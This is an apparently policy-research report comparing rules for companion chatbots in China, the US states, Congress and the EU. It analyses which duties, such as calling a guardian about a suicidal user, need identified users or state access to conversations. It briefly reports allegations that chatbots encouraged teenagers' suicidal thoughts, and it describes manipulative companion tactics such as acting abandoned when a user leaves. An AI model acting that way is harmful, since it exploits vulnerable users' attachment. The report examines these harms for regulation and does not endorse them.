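# Which rules for AI chatbots depend on state surveillance to enforce

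## Chatbot rules in China and in democracies since 2025

A companion chatbot is a conversational AI service that offers continuing emotional interaction, such as friendship, romance or comfort. Character.AI, Replika and the Chinese app Maoxiang exist largely for this purpose, and their users talk to a character, often daily and sometimes for years. A general assistant such as ChatGPT can take on the same role when someone starts confiding in it. Since 2025 governments have begun to write rules on whether these services may foster dependence, whom they may serve, what they may say and what companies must do when a user is in danger. Officials can check some of these rules by testing the product, but others work only if somebody watches the users, knows who they are or passes on what they say. Those rules raise the question of how much of people's private conversations a state has to see to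 protect them.

Deaths in the United States were a major reason for the rules. A 14-year-old in Florida killed himself after growing attached to a character on Character.AI. His mother sued the company and Google, alleging that the character had subtly encouraged his suicidal thoughts, and the case has since settled, as Singer and Sheehan (2026) recount in *China Is Worried About AI Companions. Here's What It's Doing About Them*. The family of Adam Raine, a California teenager, also says that a chatbot played a role in his suicide. China had seen no case as prominent when Singer and Sheehan wrote in February 2026, though people in Chinese policy circles often cited the Florida one. They also had worrying surveys from China. Just Security's *China's First AI Companion Rules Draw a New Line* cites a 2025 survey of more than 8,500 minors in seven provinces, in which over 20 percent tended to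 depend on AI instead of thinking for themselves, and about as many preferred chatting only with AI to talking with real people. The first figure covers AI of every kind, so it is weaker evidence about companions than the second. In the United States, 72 percent of teenagers in a Common Sense Media survey had tried an AI companion, according to PYMNTS's *States Move Ahead with AI Safeguards for Minors* (2026).

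### China's Interim Measures

China's internet regulator, the Cyberspace Administration of China (CAC), published a draft regulation for comment on 27 December 2025. Geopolitechs' *What's in China's first drafts rules to regulate AI companion addiction?* summarises an official commentary on the reasons for the draft by Li Qiangzhi of the China Academy of Information and Communications Technology. Li named leaks of users' most intimate thoughts, irrational emotional dependence that ends in social withdrawal, and danger to vulnerable people where age checks and content filters fail.

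The final text followed on 10 April 2026 and took effect on 15 July. English translations of its name vary, so this report calls it "the Interim Measures". Latham & Watkins' *China Introduces Rules for AI Companion and Emotional Interaction Services* (2026) lists the five bodies that issued it: the CAC, the National Development and Reform Commission, the Ministry of Industry and Information Technology, the Ministry of Public Security (which runs the police) and the State Administration for Market Regulation. The CAC coordinates the five bodies.

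Under Article 2, the Measures apply to a service if it is open to the public in mainland China, simulates a human's personality, thinking and way of communicating, and provides "continuous emotional interaction", meaning care, companionship or support through text, images, audio or video. Customer service, question-and-answer tools, work assistants, education and scientific research are excluded only if they involve no continuous emotional interaction, so a study bot that starts to offer companionship could be covered.

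Nobody has settled what counts as emotional interaction. Hong Yanqing, a legal scholar who sits on the CAC's technical standards committee, proposed a test while the draft was out for comment. A dialogue would count if it met two of three criteria: the system actively recognises the user's emotions, it adjusts its replies to them, and it writes in a "structured empathetic style". The final text does not include this test. Just Security observes that much of the judgement falls to the providers, and the largest of them took a cautious approach, closing their user-built personas around the July deadline but leaving their general assistants unchanged.

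The main duties are as follows, by article, in the translation that Geopolitechs' *China Rolls Out Interim Regulations on AI Human-Like Interaction Services* gives.

| Article | What the provider must do |
|---|---|
| 8 | Generate nothing that endangers national security, runs counter to "core socialist values", spreads rumours or encourages self-harm. Do not pander to users to excess, induce emotional dependence or manipulate them into unreasonable decisions. |
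| 9–10 | Keep staff and technology for managing content. Retain network logs. Be able to warn of over-dependence. Do not make it a goal to replace social contact or to addict users. |
| 11 | Train on lawfully obtained data that fits core socialist values, and inspect that data routinely. |
| 12 | Register users and obtain necessary information such as age, guardian or emergency contact. |
| 13 | Identify users at risk. Soothe those in extreme distress and urge them to seek help. If a user clearly intends self-harm or suicide, or faces major financial loss, intervene and promptly contact the guardian or emergency contact. |
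| 14 | Offer minors no virtual partners or relatives. Get a guardian's consent before offering other companion services to children under 14. Identify minors and move them to a "minor mode" with controls for guardians. |
| 15 | Guide elderly users towards healthy use and warn them prominently of risks. |
| 16–17 | Protect conversations with encryption and access controls. Keep them from third parties unless the law provides otherwise or the user expressly consents. Let users copy and delete them. Audit the handling of minors' data. |
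| 18–19 | Tell users that they are dealing with AI, and remind them when they show signs of over-dependence. After two hours of continuous use, draw attention to the time. Let users leave at once. |
| 22–23 | Carry out a security assessment at launch, after major changes and on passing 1 million registered or 100,000 monthly active users. Send the report to the provincial CAC office. |
| 26 | File the service's algorithm with the CAC, which verifies the filing every year. |

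Latham & Watkins note that companion services must also follow China's earlier rules on recommendation algorithms (2022), synthetic media (2023) and generative AI (2023). The synthetic-media rules already require providers to verify users' real identities, so the Measures did not need to create that duty.

The fines are small, and a large company has far more to fear from an order to stop its service. Under Article 30, regulators first apply the penalties in other laws, such as the Personal Information Protection Law. If those laws have no relevant provision, officials may warn the provider, criticise it publicly, order corrections within a deadline and make it suspend new registrations. If the provider refuses to correct the problem, or the case is serious, they order it to stop the service and may add a fine of RMB 10,000 to 100,000 (about US$1,500 to 15,000). If a violation has harmed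 someone's life, health or safety, the fine is RMB 100,000 to 200,000 (at most about US$30,000). By comparison, industry estimates put China's AI companion market at RMB 50 billion in 2025.

### What changed between the draft and the final text

The draft covered any public service that simulated human traits and engaged in emotional interaction. Singer and Sheehan noted that nearly every public chatbot does this if a user prompts it to, and they doubted that the CAC would burden the whole industry. The regulators did narrow the scope, adding the word "continuous" and the list of excluded services.

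The final version also dropped the requirement in Article 11 of the draft that a human operator take over the conversation whenever a user explicitly proposed suicide or self-harm. That would have been hard to staff, and the scholar Jeremy Daum had objected that a stranger suddenly joining a conversation the user thought was private might make things worse. The company must still intervene and contact a guardian or emergency contact, but no employee has to join the chat.

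The text became stricter for minors. The draft would have let a child use an emotional companionship service with a guardian's explicit consent. Article 14 now forbids virtual partners and virtual relatives for everyone under 18, even with a guardian's consent. Consent now applies only to milder services for children under 14. The text no longer includes the draft's ban on imitating the relatives of elderly users.

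Some less prominent edits matter more for surveillance, and their effects are mixed. The draft required providers to assess each user's emotions and degree of dependence. The final text does not expressly require this, although a provider must still act when it "discovers" over-dependence. The draft also required companies that found major security risks involving users to report to the authorities. Article 24 now requires them to restrict or stop the service and keep records, but does not mention a report, which removes one route by which information about a person in trouble would have reached the state. However, the regulators also loosened the limits on what companies may collect about everyone. The draft required guardian and emergency-contact details only from minors and the elderly, while Article 12 refers to users in general.

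Industry won a partial concession on training data. The draft barred companies from training on any user's conversations without that user's separate consent, which Singer and Sheehan called the draft's heaviest burden and the provision most likely to be softened. Article 16 now requires separate consent only for conversation data that counts as sensitive personal information. The fines are new, as the draft provided only for warnings, public criticism, correction orders and suspension.

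### State laws in the United States

The United States has no federal law on companion chatbots, but states have passed their own. The Future of Privacy Forum's *2026 Chatbot Legislation Tracker* (2026) counts nearly 100 state chatbot bills introduced in 2026. *What 12 State 'Companion Bot' Laws Demand of AI Providers* (Tobey, Carr and Atleson, 2026) compares the companion chatbot laws that twelve states had by the start of September. All twelve require providers to tell users that they are talking to an AI and to have a protocol for detecting expressions of suicidal thinking or self-harm and referring users to help.

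New York's law was the first, in November 2025. It contains little beyond those two duties, requires the reminder that the companion is not human to be repeated every few hours, and has no extra rules for minors. On 28 October 2026 Governor Kathy Hochul signed a second law, which bans a dozen "unsafe AI companion features" for users under 18. Levy (2026) reports in *New York enacts ban on 'unsafe' chatbot behavior with kids* that the state attorney general can sue a developer that breaks the new law, and that a court could award damages, shut the chatbot down or have data destroyed. The law takes effect on 1 January 2027.

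California's SB 243, which Governor Gavin Newsom signed in October 2025, has been in force since 1 January 2026. Operators must disclose that a chatbot is an AI whenever a reasonable person might mistake it for a human, and maintain a protocol against suicide and self-harm content. If an operator knows that a user is a minor, it must also tell that user that the chatbot is an AI, suggest a break every three hours and take reasonable measures against sexually explicit material. People harmed by a violation can sue for damages.

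The law defines a companion chatbot as a system that gives human-like responses, is "capable of meeting a user's social needs" and can sustain a relationship over several interactions. This definition is broader than China's. Eichen and Leong (2026) note in *Adam's Law* that it may well cover a general-purpose assistant that remembers past conversations, even if its maker did not intend it as a companion.

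California tightened its rules in September 2026, when Newsom signed SB 1119, known as Adam's Law, which replaces SB 243's rules for minors. The law is part of a package that Lecher (2026) describes in *California enacts laws restricting chatbots and banning teens from 'addictive' social media*. Operators must either determine every user's age or give everyone the protections meant for children. Operators that admit children must also assess the risks to them before releasing a new or substantially modified chatbot, publish a child safety policy and undergo independent audits. Most of these duties start on 1 July 2027.

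Oregon's SB 1546 and Washington's HB 2225 both take effect on 1 January 2027. They deal with acute harms: suicide, self-harm, sexual exploitation and, for minors only, certain manipulative tactics, such as reward loops or messages in which the chatbot acts abandoned when the user tries to leave. Washington's law also requires the provider to stop its chatbot from expressly claiming to be human, whether the user is an adult or a child. Oregon's law is more detailed on crises and requires the provider to have an additional intervention, designed using clinical best practice, for users who keep expressing suicidal thoughts after receiving a crisis line's details.

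Most of the twelve laws compared by Tobey and colleagues protect minors only where the provider knows, or has reason to know, that the user is a minor. Colorado requires commercially reasonable efforts to estimate age, and Georgia does so where the risk of sexually explicit content justifies it. Connecticut instead prohibits offering a minor any companion bot that is, to a reasonably foreseeable degree, capable of certain harmful interactions.

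American laws written specifically for companion chatbots contain nothing for adults that resembles China's general ban on inducing dependence. If a company designs a companion to be as absorbing as possible for a lonely 40-year-old, these laws require little more than disclosing that the companion is a machine and responding to talk of suicide.

### The KIDS Act and its rivals in Congress

No federal chatbot measure has passed more than one chamber of Congress. The House of Representatives passed the Kids Internet and Digital Safety (KIDS) Act on 29 June 2026 by 267 votes to 117, according to Roll Call's *Kids bill faces uncertainty after House passage* (2026). Most of the bill concerns online platforms in general, which would need "reasonable policies" against harms such as sexual exploitation and drug sales. It would also require parental controls for chatbots and stop them from presenting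 themselves as licensed professionals. The committee text that the U.S. House of Representatives (2026) published in March, which members have since amended, also provided for a study of chatbots and minors' mental health. Under a late compromise, states could keep or pass stricter laws.

Supporters of a competing Senate bill, the Kids Online Safety Act, consider the House version too weak because it lacks a "duty of care", a legal obligation on platforms to prevent harms such as eating disorders and depression. Liu (2026) reports in *Senate Committee Advances Four Bills Aimed at Protecting Children Online* that the Senate Commerce Committee sent the Senate bill and three others to the floor on 5 August. One of the three, the CHATBOT Act, would require family accounts that let parents oversee a child's use of chatbots, according to the committee's *Commerce Committee Advances Kids Online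 Safety Legislation*. The GUARD Act, which the Senate Judiciary Committee approved unanimously in April, would require age verification and restrict companion chatbots for minors.

After the August vote, the House and Senate still had to work out their differences (Hagen 2026, *Senate panel approves Blumenthal's Kids Online Safety Act*). At the end of October, Levy still described Congress as doing little to regulate AI.

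### The European Union

The EU has no law specifically on companion chatbots and regulates them through general ones, chiefly the AI Act, its 2024 regulation of AI systems. Geopolitechs explains how the Act applies. The Act bans manipulating people with techniques they cannot consciously detect, and exploiting weaknesses linked to age or mental condition, when either changes behaviour in harmful ways. Both bans could apply to companion chatbots. A companion used in a sensitive field such as education or health care may count as "high-risk", and its provider must then assess risks, document the system, arrange human oversight and pass a conformity assessment before selling it. An ordinary consumer companion is not automatically high-risk, though the European Commission can add high-risk categories later.

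Geopolitechs argues that a bot designed to hook its users would clearly break the prohibitions. That seems too confident, because a regulator would have to show a prohibited technique and a resulting harm, and many companion bots keep people coming back by being pleasant.

Regulators can act more directly through data protection law. Italy's data protection authority imposed a heavy penalty on Replika and ordered it to suspend data processing and fix its age checks, well before any government had written a law on companion chatbots.

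### Filing before launch and lawsuits after harm

Chatbot rules in China and the American states share several requirements, including a reminder to take a break, which comes after two hours of use in China and three in California under SB 243. They differ in how they make companies comply.

From the start, a Chinese provider must assess its own service, send the report to the provincial CAC office and file its algorithm. App stores must verify the assessment and the filing, and act against apps that break the rules, for instance by refusing to list them. Provincial officials review the reports in writing each year, may inspect the company's premises and can summon its head after a serious incident. "Prior approval" is a slightly loose name for this system, because the Measures do not create a licence that a regulator grants or refuses. In practice, though, a company that skips the assessment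 or the filing should have trouble reaching users, because app stores can refuse to list its app.

American enforcement mostly begins after a product is on the market and somebody complains. California lets individuals sue under SB 243. New York's attorney general can sue under the new law, and in October 2026 eight states sued OpenAI under their existing consumer protection statutes, alleging that its chatbot had hurt children and deceived adults. This approach leaves companies free to choose their own safeguards but liable for damages if those safeguards fail. Enforcement can also be slow. In September 2025 the Federal Trade Commission, the federal consumer protection agency, ordered seven companies to explain how they test companion chatbots for safety. Nearly a year later, the inquiry had led to no rule, settlement or enforcement action, according to Just Security.

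The contrast Singer and Sheehan drew in February has since narrowed. Adam's Law will require companies to assess risks before release and submit to audits, which moves California some way towards checking products in advance, though independent auditors will do much of what provincial officials do in China. China's advance checks also address the central concern, emotional dependence, only indirectly. The assessment under Article 23 covers training data, crisis handling, protection of minors and several other matters, but it has no separate heading for emotional dependence and covers it only through figures on how many people use the service and for how long.

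## What state surveillance capacity is and when a rule depends on it

The usage figures in a Chinese provider's assessment report are totals, so an official can't learn anything about a particular user from them. Such figures may be enough to order a company to fix its product, but they don't help find one person who is in danger or has said something forbidden. A state needs surveillance capacity to do that, which this report defines as the ability to identify users, have their activity recorded, obtain the records and act on them, at the scale of a population. The definition includes scale because almost any police force can do these things to a handful of suspects.

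### The parts of surveillance capacity

The broader political science concept of state capacity helps explain why these abilities are of little use separately. *State Capacity as Power* (Lindvall and Teorell 2016) defines it as the strength of the causal link between the policies a government adopts and the outcomes it wants. If two governments adopt the same policy, the one with more capacity is more likely to get the outcome it wants. The main resources that strengthen this link are revenue, a well-trained and reliable workforce, and information.

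Information is indispensable when a government relies on punishment. Suppose it wants people to do y and some of them would rather not. In Lindvall and Teorell's notation, the threat of punishment works on a person when

u(y) > u(~y) − u(punishment),

where u(y) is what the person gains by complying, u(~y) is the gain from disobeying and u(punishment) is what the punishment costs. Officials can impose that cost only if they can tell who disobeyed. A government that wanted to punish adults for lending their chatbot accounts to children, for example, would have to know who was typing.

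Scholars call a population "legible" when the state knows who its people are, where they live and what they own. The term comes from James Scott's 1998 book *Seeing Like a State*. *No taxation without informational foundation* (vom Hau, Peres-Cajías and Soifer 2023) calls a state's ability to know these things "information capacity". Its main measure comes from censuses. If suspiciously many people give ages ending in 0 or 5, the state probably has no good record of when they were born. Countries that do well on this measure also tend to collect more tax.

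In the 19th century, Chile and Argentina set up statistics offices with only a handful of officials, who drew on the Catholic Church's existing records of births and deaths. A state can acquire information capacity with few staff if another organisation has already done the recording, as chatbot companies have.

Officials cannot always use the records that the state collects. Chinese agencies have long held data that other agencies could not see, a problem that *Information capacity and social order* (2022) calls "information islands". Local governments adopted new data platforms mainly to link the data held by separate agencies.

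Somebody also has to act on what the records show. In an interview with China Books Review (2024), the political scientist Minxin Pei described informants whose handlers regularly ask them what they have heard. People agree to inform partly out of fear and partly because the Communist Party controls the economy and access to future opportunities. How well this works varies by place. In *The Social Foundation of Digital Control*, Chen and Zhan (2025) studied four urban and rural communities during the COVID-19 pandemic, when China used health and travel codes on phones to control movement. They argue that research on the capacity of the state as a whole misses large differences in what local authorities do with such tools.

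China's social credit system needs much the same combination. It is a set of schemes that reward conduct the state considers trustworthy and punish conduct it does not. *Rule of Trust*, by Chen, Lin and Liu, divides the system into gathering information, sharing it, labelling people and imposing joint sanctions, in which several agencies penalise the same person or company.

### Supervisory power, commercial surveillance and political will

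A government can regulate companies strictly without watching the people who use their products. This report calls a state's power over companies supervisory power, which includes licences, filings, inspections and fines. China's corporate social credit system is an elaborate example. *China's Corporate Social Credit System* reports that it uses data to monitor companies and adjusts regulatory scrutiny and market access accordingly. Democracies use supervisory power too, as in the Federal Trade Commission's inquiry into companion chatbots. The distinction between supervising companies and watching users can blur in practice, because a regulator that can close a company has a lot of leverage when it asks for the company's data.

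Companies also monitor users for their own, mostly commercial, reasons. Microsoft launched the companion Xiaoice in China in 2014, and by 2017 it had more than 200 million users, some of whom told it about heartbreak and suicidal thoughts, according to Asia Times. Replika, which has many users in Germany, France and the UK, retains past discussions and asks about users' emotional states. No government had to order this monitoring, and it adds to a state's surveillance capacity only to the extent that the state can obtain the records or direct what the company does with them.

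The absence of a rule does not prove that a state could not enforce it. Vom Hau and colleagues report broad agreement among scholars that a state has capacity regardless of how it uses it, so a government may be able to do something and not want to. Xin (2026), in *价值嵌入与程序防御* (roughly, "value embedding and procedural defence"), compares China's draft rules with the New York and California laws and finds a difference in aims. In Xin's account, American law treats AI as a neutral tool and lets adults decide what sort of relationship they have with it, intervening only in extreme cases such as suicide. The Chinese approach starts from the user's vulnerability and seeks to protect social relationships and values. If Xin is right, American legislators would probably decline to monitor adults' attachment to chatbots even if they had the means. It is therefore hard to infer surveillance capacity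 just by comparing the two countries' rules.

### Four levels of observation

It is easier to ask of each rule how much of the user somebody must see. The scale below is this report's own.

| Level | What the rule requires someone to see |
|---|---|
| 0 | Nothing about the user. |
| 1 | The provider sees a session or an account, without knowing who the person is. |
| 2 | The provider sees someone whose identity, age or contacts it knows. |
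| 3 | The state receives what the provider saw, or can demand it. |

A rule's level describes what the rule itself needs. Police in many countries can demand stored conversations during a criminal investigation, but that possibility doesn't count toward the level. If it did, nearly every rule that leaves a record would be at level 3.

Chinese providers must show users a reminder after two hours of continuous use. A provider can do this with a timer that starts with the session, without knowing the user's name or reading the conversation, so the rule is at level 1. An inspector can check compliance by opening the app and chatting for two hours. The Interim Measures leave unclear whether a five-minute break resets the clock, and a user can avoid the message by switching to another app. These gaps hardly matter for a reminder, which the user is free to ignore anyway, but they would matter a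 great deal for a compulsory limit. To stop a determined user after two hours, companies would have to recognise the same person on different accounts and services, which they could do reliably only if they knew who the person was.

The duty to call a guardian or emergency contact about a suicidal user is much more demanding. The provider needs a name and a working phone number from registration. It also has to read what the user wrote, by software or otherwise, and decide whether it expressed a clear intention or was a joke, a song lyric or a line in a role-play. This puts the rule at level 2. The state does not have to see the conversation or know about the call.

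Enforcement could push the rule to a higher level, though, depending partly on how thoroughly the state wants to check compliance. An inspector can register an invented user, give a colleague's number as the emergency contact, type a suicidal message and see whether the phone rings. This tests the system only on phrases the inspector thought of. To find out how often it misses real people, someone has to examine real conversations, and if officials insist on doing this themselves, the rule reaches level 3. They could instead accept an outside auditor's findings or wait for complaints.

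### Why some rules might not travel

The case for thinking that some of China's rules cannot work elsewhere has four steps:

1. Regulators can enforce some rules only if somebody observes identifiable users.
2. Observing them across a whole population takes state infrastructure.
3. China has that infrastructure, while democracies lack it or forbid it.
4. Democracies therefore cannot adopt those rules and make them work.

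The call to a guardian is good evidence for the opening claim, because product design cannot supply the phone number of an unknown user's guardian. But the conclusion also depends on the two claims in between, which people are most likely to take for granted because of what they have heard about China.

### Who does the watching

Private companies already do much of the observing attributed to the state in this argument. Almost all Chinese AI companies use data from user interactions to keep training their models, according to Singer and Sheehan. ChinAI's *Big Tech v. the Chinese Government in New AI Companion Regs* explains that before the Interim Measures, a national standard let them do so by default as long as users could reach the opt-out within four clicks. Replika, a service sold in Europe, keeps similar material in its memory of past discussions. An American company with a parent's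 number on file could run the same kind of software on a teenager's messages and make the same call to the parent.

The Interim Measures rely on the provider to register the user, keep the logs, identify the danger and make the call. The provincial regulator's yearly reviews mainly cover paperwork. Under Article 22 the regulator shares information from the assessment reports with other departments, but the text does not set up a regular flow of individual conversations to the state. Chen and Xu's *State, Society, and Market* makes a similar point about Chinese AI governance in general. Its case studies, on protecting minors and regulating content, describe a system in which companies and social organisations share the work with the state.

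A state that can order companies to keep logs has one part of surveillance capacity, the recording of activity, just as Chile had the use of the Church's registers. There is therefore some truth in calling such logging state surveillance. But ordering it takes a law and a regulator, which democracies also have, rather than a Chinese-style police apparatus.

The state is harder to replace when a company cannot rely on what users tell it. A 15-year-old can claim to be 30, or enter a friend's number as the guardian's. Catching this takes outside proof of age or family relationship, and governments hold many of the records that could supply it. A company also cannot send anyone to the user's home if the emergency contact does not pick up. The claim that observation takes state infrastructure is therefore true of some duties, especially where users have a reason to lie, but not of all. A voluntary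 emergency contact needs very little from the state, while requiring the provider to verify a guardian's identity may need a good deal.

### What the Chinese state can obtain

Few people would dispute that China has great surveillance capacity. AP's *How Silicon Valley enabled the digital police state in China* (2025) describes police systems that combine data on texts, calls, payments, flights, DNA samples, and water and power use to find people the authorities consider suspicious. AP calls the result the world's largest and most sophisticated digital surveillance state.

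Language models may now reduce the need for staff. *The party's AI* (2025), from the Australian think tank ASPI, draws on procurement documents, job advertisements and tests of the models. It finds that the Chinese Communist Party uses language models and other AI to automate censorship and enhance surveillance, and has encouraged a market in censorship technology, which makes compliance cheaper for companies. *Digital Rights Report* (2026), from the campaign group Human Rights in China, notes that private Chinese companies are developing tools for the state that build detailed profiles of individuals and predict their behaviour.

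The state cannot always readily obtain what a large technology company knows. The best-documented example is consumer credit. In 2018 the People's Bank of China, the central bank, launched a company called Baihang to pool data on people's loans. The bank made Tencent, Alibaba's affiliate Ant Financial and six other companies shareholders, expecting them to hand over their data. *Tencent, Alibaba refuse to disclose user data to state-backed credit company* (Jao 2019) reports that by September 2019 only three of the eight had agreed, not including Tencent or Ant. The China scholars Martin Chorzempa and Samm Sacks, quoted in ChinAI, call the lack of basic data sharing one of the most overlooked obstacles to building the social credit system.

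The companies had commercial reasons to refuse. *The Digital Dilemma* (Stockmann and Luo, 2025) argues that large Chinese platforms tend to censor less than smaller ones and are more resistant to sharing user data, because their profits depend on keeping users, who may leave a platform that feels too intrusive. The state also depends on the platforms' expertise and infrastructure, which gives them some bargaining power. But they have a close relationship with the government they bargain with. *Governing Digital China* (Stockmann and Luo, 2025), which contains the chapter, describes Tencent, Sina, Baidu and Alibaba as "consultants and insiders to the state".

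The credit case shows how far the bargaining goes. A Tencent employee told the Financial Times in 2019 that the companies might have complied if the central bank itself had asked, rather than a separate, lower body. In 2020 regulators halted the $37 billion stock market launch of Ant Group (formerly Ant Financial) and made the company restructure. By September 2021 its credit service Huabei was sending data to the central bank's credit database, Euronews (2021) reported. Huabei and a sister service had served about 500 million people in a year. Huabei said it would report credit limits and usage, with users' authorisation, but not what people had bought. Users had little choice about giving authorisation, since those who refused could no longer use the service, according to the Taipei Times (2021).

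In return, Ant got a stake in a planned credit-scoring company, Qiantang. Euronews (2021) also reported that two months later the central bank accepted the company's application, under which Ant and a state-backed investor would each own 35 percent. Qiantang did not receive its licence until November 2024, according to Xinhua/KPL's *China approves third firm on personal credit reporting* (2024).

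Other companies kept resisting. The central bank later ordered more than a dozen of them, including Tencent and the delivery company Meituan, to share data with state-backed credit scorers. The data ranged from shopping records to travel history, according to Central Banking's *PBoC pushes big techs to hand over user data, report says*. Some companies objected that they earned a lot of money from the data and that a competitor, JD.com, owned a quarter of one of the scorers, China Banking News reported.

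Chinese companies can delay and narrow a demand for data, particularly when it comes from a weak agency and threatens their income. Ant handed over the data once the government used its supervisory power over the company. The dispute over the draft chatbot rules is consistent with this. Jeffrey Ding, the political scientist who writes ChinAI, expected companies to resist the consent requirement for training data and the requirement that the data fit core socialist values. The final text softened the first requirement and kept the second.

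The credit case is also a poor guide to what would happen if the police wanted one user's conversations with a companion chatbot. Baihang wanted companies' whole databases, which are commercially valuable. A company would lose much less by handing over one person's chat history, and it would risk much more by refusing the police than it did by refusing Baihang. China Justice Observer explains that under Chinese criminal procedure, police, prosecutors and courts may collect evidence from any company, and internet companies must give technical assistance in criminal and state security cases.

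### What limits the state in a democracy

Many democracies have the means to obtain private data. Geopolitechs notes that the Foreign Intelligence Surveillance Act and the CLOUD Act allow American authorities to collect data from private companies, and that the national security laws of many US allies contain similar provisions. The think tank CEPA writes that American intelligence laws still allow "sweeping access to foreign data", which is why the United States has repeatedly won and lost the EU's approval for transfers of Europeans' personal data. But democracies generally do not have a system that routinely ties a whole population's conversations with companion chatbots to verified identities and passes them to officials, though they have many of the components and use them for narrower purposes.

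Lindvall and Teorell explain why this need not make the two kinds of state alike. They use *Alice in Wonderland* to illustrate the sociologist Michael Mann's distinction between despotic and infrastructural power. A state's despotic power is like the Red Queen's ability to order that someone's head be cut off, and its infrastructural power is like her ability to hunt Alice down. A modern democracy may be very good at hunting people down, but it is a democracy because society has comparable power over the state and can control whom it hunts and why. On this view, a free country does not need a weak state, and the phrase "lack it or forbid it" overemphasizes "lack".

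Chinese law also has formal limits. For example, Article 16 of the Interim Measures restricts giving conversations to third parties. According to Geopolitechs, regulators also deleted a passage from a separate data security regulation saying that government agencies had the authority to request data from technology platforms. Someone who read only these texts might conclude that a Chinese user's conversations were about as safe as an American's.

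That conclusion would be wrong, because Article 16 makes an exception for whatever other laws provide, and no independent court polices it. The deletion from the data regulation left powers under other laws in place. CSIS's *Can Chinese Firms Be Truly Private* explains that the National Intelligence Law of 2017 obliges all companies in China to provide data that the authorities consider necessary for national security. It also describes other ways of influencing a private company, such as a "golden share", which is a state holding with special rights, or a Communist Party branch inside the firm. An American company can ask a court to block a demand for data it thinks is unlawful, and sometimes wins. Lindvall and Teorell note that judicial independence requires that nobody else controls judges' decisions and that the government carries them out. Chinese courts work under the leadership of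 the Communist Party, so neither a company nor a user can count on them to stop a security agency.

The reply is strong, but it concerns what the state may do with conversations once they exist, while the original argument was about whether a democracy could enforce the rules at all. A democracy could require companies to call a teenager's parents, and the companies could do so without any official seeing a message. For rules that do require officials to see conversations, the obstacles in a democracy are mostly legal. Legislators could remove some of them by passing another law, and the records that companies keep for a protective purpose would already exist when that law passed.

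## Monitoring users for emotional dependence

Emotional dependence here means reliance on a chatbot strong enough to harm the user's wellbeing or relationships. It is harder to detect than a wish to die stated in a single message, which software has a fair chance of finding. Dependence can develop over months of messages that each look ordinary, so a company has to follow the same account over time to notice it. The company doesn't have to know whose account it is, so in principle this monitoring stays at level 1, where the provider sees an account and the state sees nothing.

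### What Chinese providers have to look for

The draft would have required companies to assess the emotions and dependence of users in general, including people who were content.

The final text is looser. Article 10 still requires providers to be able to warn of overdependence and, in Geopolitechs' translation, to have a vaguer capability of "guiding emotional boundaries". Article 18 still requires a reminder, which a provider can deliver as a pop-up.

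A company probably can't escape Article 18 by never checking for dependence, because Article 10 demands a capability that depends on some way of telling whom to warn. Duan, Wang and colleagues (2026), in *AI 拟人化交互的监管主线与合规边界* (roughly, "the main line of regulation and the compliance boundaries of anthropomorphic AI interaction"), a commentary from the law firm Han Kun, read Article 13 as a minimum responsibility to identify risks and respond to them. But a company could meet a minimum responsibility with something much cruder than a dependence score for every user, such as acting only when someone says outright that they can't stop.

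The Measures require companies to warn users about overdependence but set no threshold for it. TC260, the CAC's technical standards committee, is drafting a mandatory standard that is supposed to supply some of the missing detail, titled "Basic Security Requirements for Anthropomorphic Interactive Services of Artificial Intelligence". According to *SAC/TC260 First Standards Week of 2026* (2026), a report by SESEC, a European project that follows Chinese standards, the proposal has a basic and an enhanced level. The main subjects of debate included over-reliance, users' control over what a chatbot remembers, and the protection of children. The working group's leaders expected approval for publication in April 2027, nine months after the Measures took effect.

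The Chinese scholars Dong and Wang (2026), in *人工智能拟人化互动服务的精准监管及其实现* (roughly, "precise regulation of anthropomorphic AI services and how to achieve it"), argue that the Measures use too simple a criterion for deciding who is vulnerable. They propose also considering the user's mental state. This is sensible as protection, since a depressed 40-year-old may be in more danger than a cheerful 75-year-old. But companies would have to keep checking users' mental states, which change, whereas they can learn a user's age once, at registration.

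### Hong Yanqing's test for emotional interaction

Someone must decide whether the Measures cover a service before asking whether its users are dependent. Hong Yanqing's two-out-of-three test, as Singer and Sheehan describe it, is the most precise way to decide this so far. Its criteria are active emotion recognition, output that depends on that recognition, and an empathetic style. All three are features of the chatbot, so an inspector could apply the test to a trial account without opening any real conversations.

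The criteria can produce odd results. A maths tutor that detects a pupil's frustration and switches to easier examples meets the first two, though few people would call it a companion. An app that answers every message with the same scripted warmth meets only the third, so it is not covered. The first criterion is also hard to apply to a language model, because the same network usually detects the user's mood and writes the reply, leaving no separate emotion-recognition component that someone could find switched on or off.

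A more serious problem is that the rules give companies that want to stay outside them a reason not to look for distress. If the maker of a general assistant adds a distress detector and has the assistant answer more gently when it goes off, this safety feature makes the assistant meet the first two criteria. Regulators could avoid this by exempting recognition used only for safety. In practice, the word "continuous" in the final text partly has this effect, because an assistant that responds to a user's distress on one evening is hardly offering continuous companionship.

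### Heavy use, attachment, distress and dependence

A person can use a chatbot heavily, be attached to it and be in distress without being dependent in the sense used here, which requires that the reliance do harm. Heavy use means spending many hours with the chatbot. Attachment means the user looks forward to talking with it and would miss it if it disappeared. Distress is a painful state at a particular moment, and it may be unrelated to the chatbot.

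The interviews in *Boundaries set for AI companionship* (China Daily, 2026) show that outward signs of emotional dependence can be very misleading. Zhao Jie, a 27-year-old administrator in Beijing, always had her phone in her hand and grew anxious when she couldn't reach her chatbot. She concluded that she was dependent and went back to counselling. Zhang Dian, a doctoral student, uses AI for study, daily life and comfort, and is happy to spend more than ten hours a day with it. Wang Meili, a chemist waiting anxiously for a journal's decision, sent a chatbot a crying emoji and asked for a hug. A timer would flag Zhang first, and software that searched messages for affection might flag Wang. Only Zhao describes herself as having been dependent, and her clearest symptom was the anxiety she felt when she wasn't using the chatbot.

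Beijing Review's *New rules to reduce emotional dependency on AI* (2026) opens with Chen Xiulan, a 78-year-old retired teacher who has talked to her smart speaker every day for two years. She asks about the weather and thanks it for the answer. These exchanges seem harmless, but someone who knew only how often she talked to the speaker might see a warning sign of emotional dependence.

Someone can use a companion chatbot heavily, become attached to it and still benefit by any ordinary standard. In an invented but realistic case, a woman with multiple sclerosis who seldom leaves her flat talks to one for five hours a day and is fond of it. Since she started, she has slept better and phoned her sister more often.

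*Harmful Traits of AI Companions* (Knox, Bradford and colleagues, 2025) defines a companion as harmful to someone if that person is worse off overall than they would have been without it, or than they would have been if it had been designed more responsibly. The woman in the flat is no worse off than she would be without a companion. Whether she is worse off than she would be with a more responsibly designed one depends on the product. If her companion acts wounded whenever she says goodnight, she might be better off than with no companion and still worse off than with a more responsibly designed one.

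This seems the right way to think about dependence, but it makes dependence hard to detect, because no log contains either of the imagined worlds. The company can see five hours of conversation, but not whether she would otherwise have spent them with friends or watching television.

### How detection works

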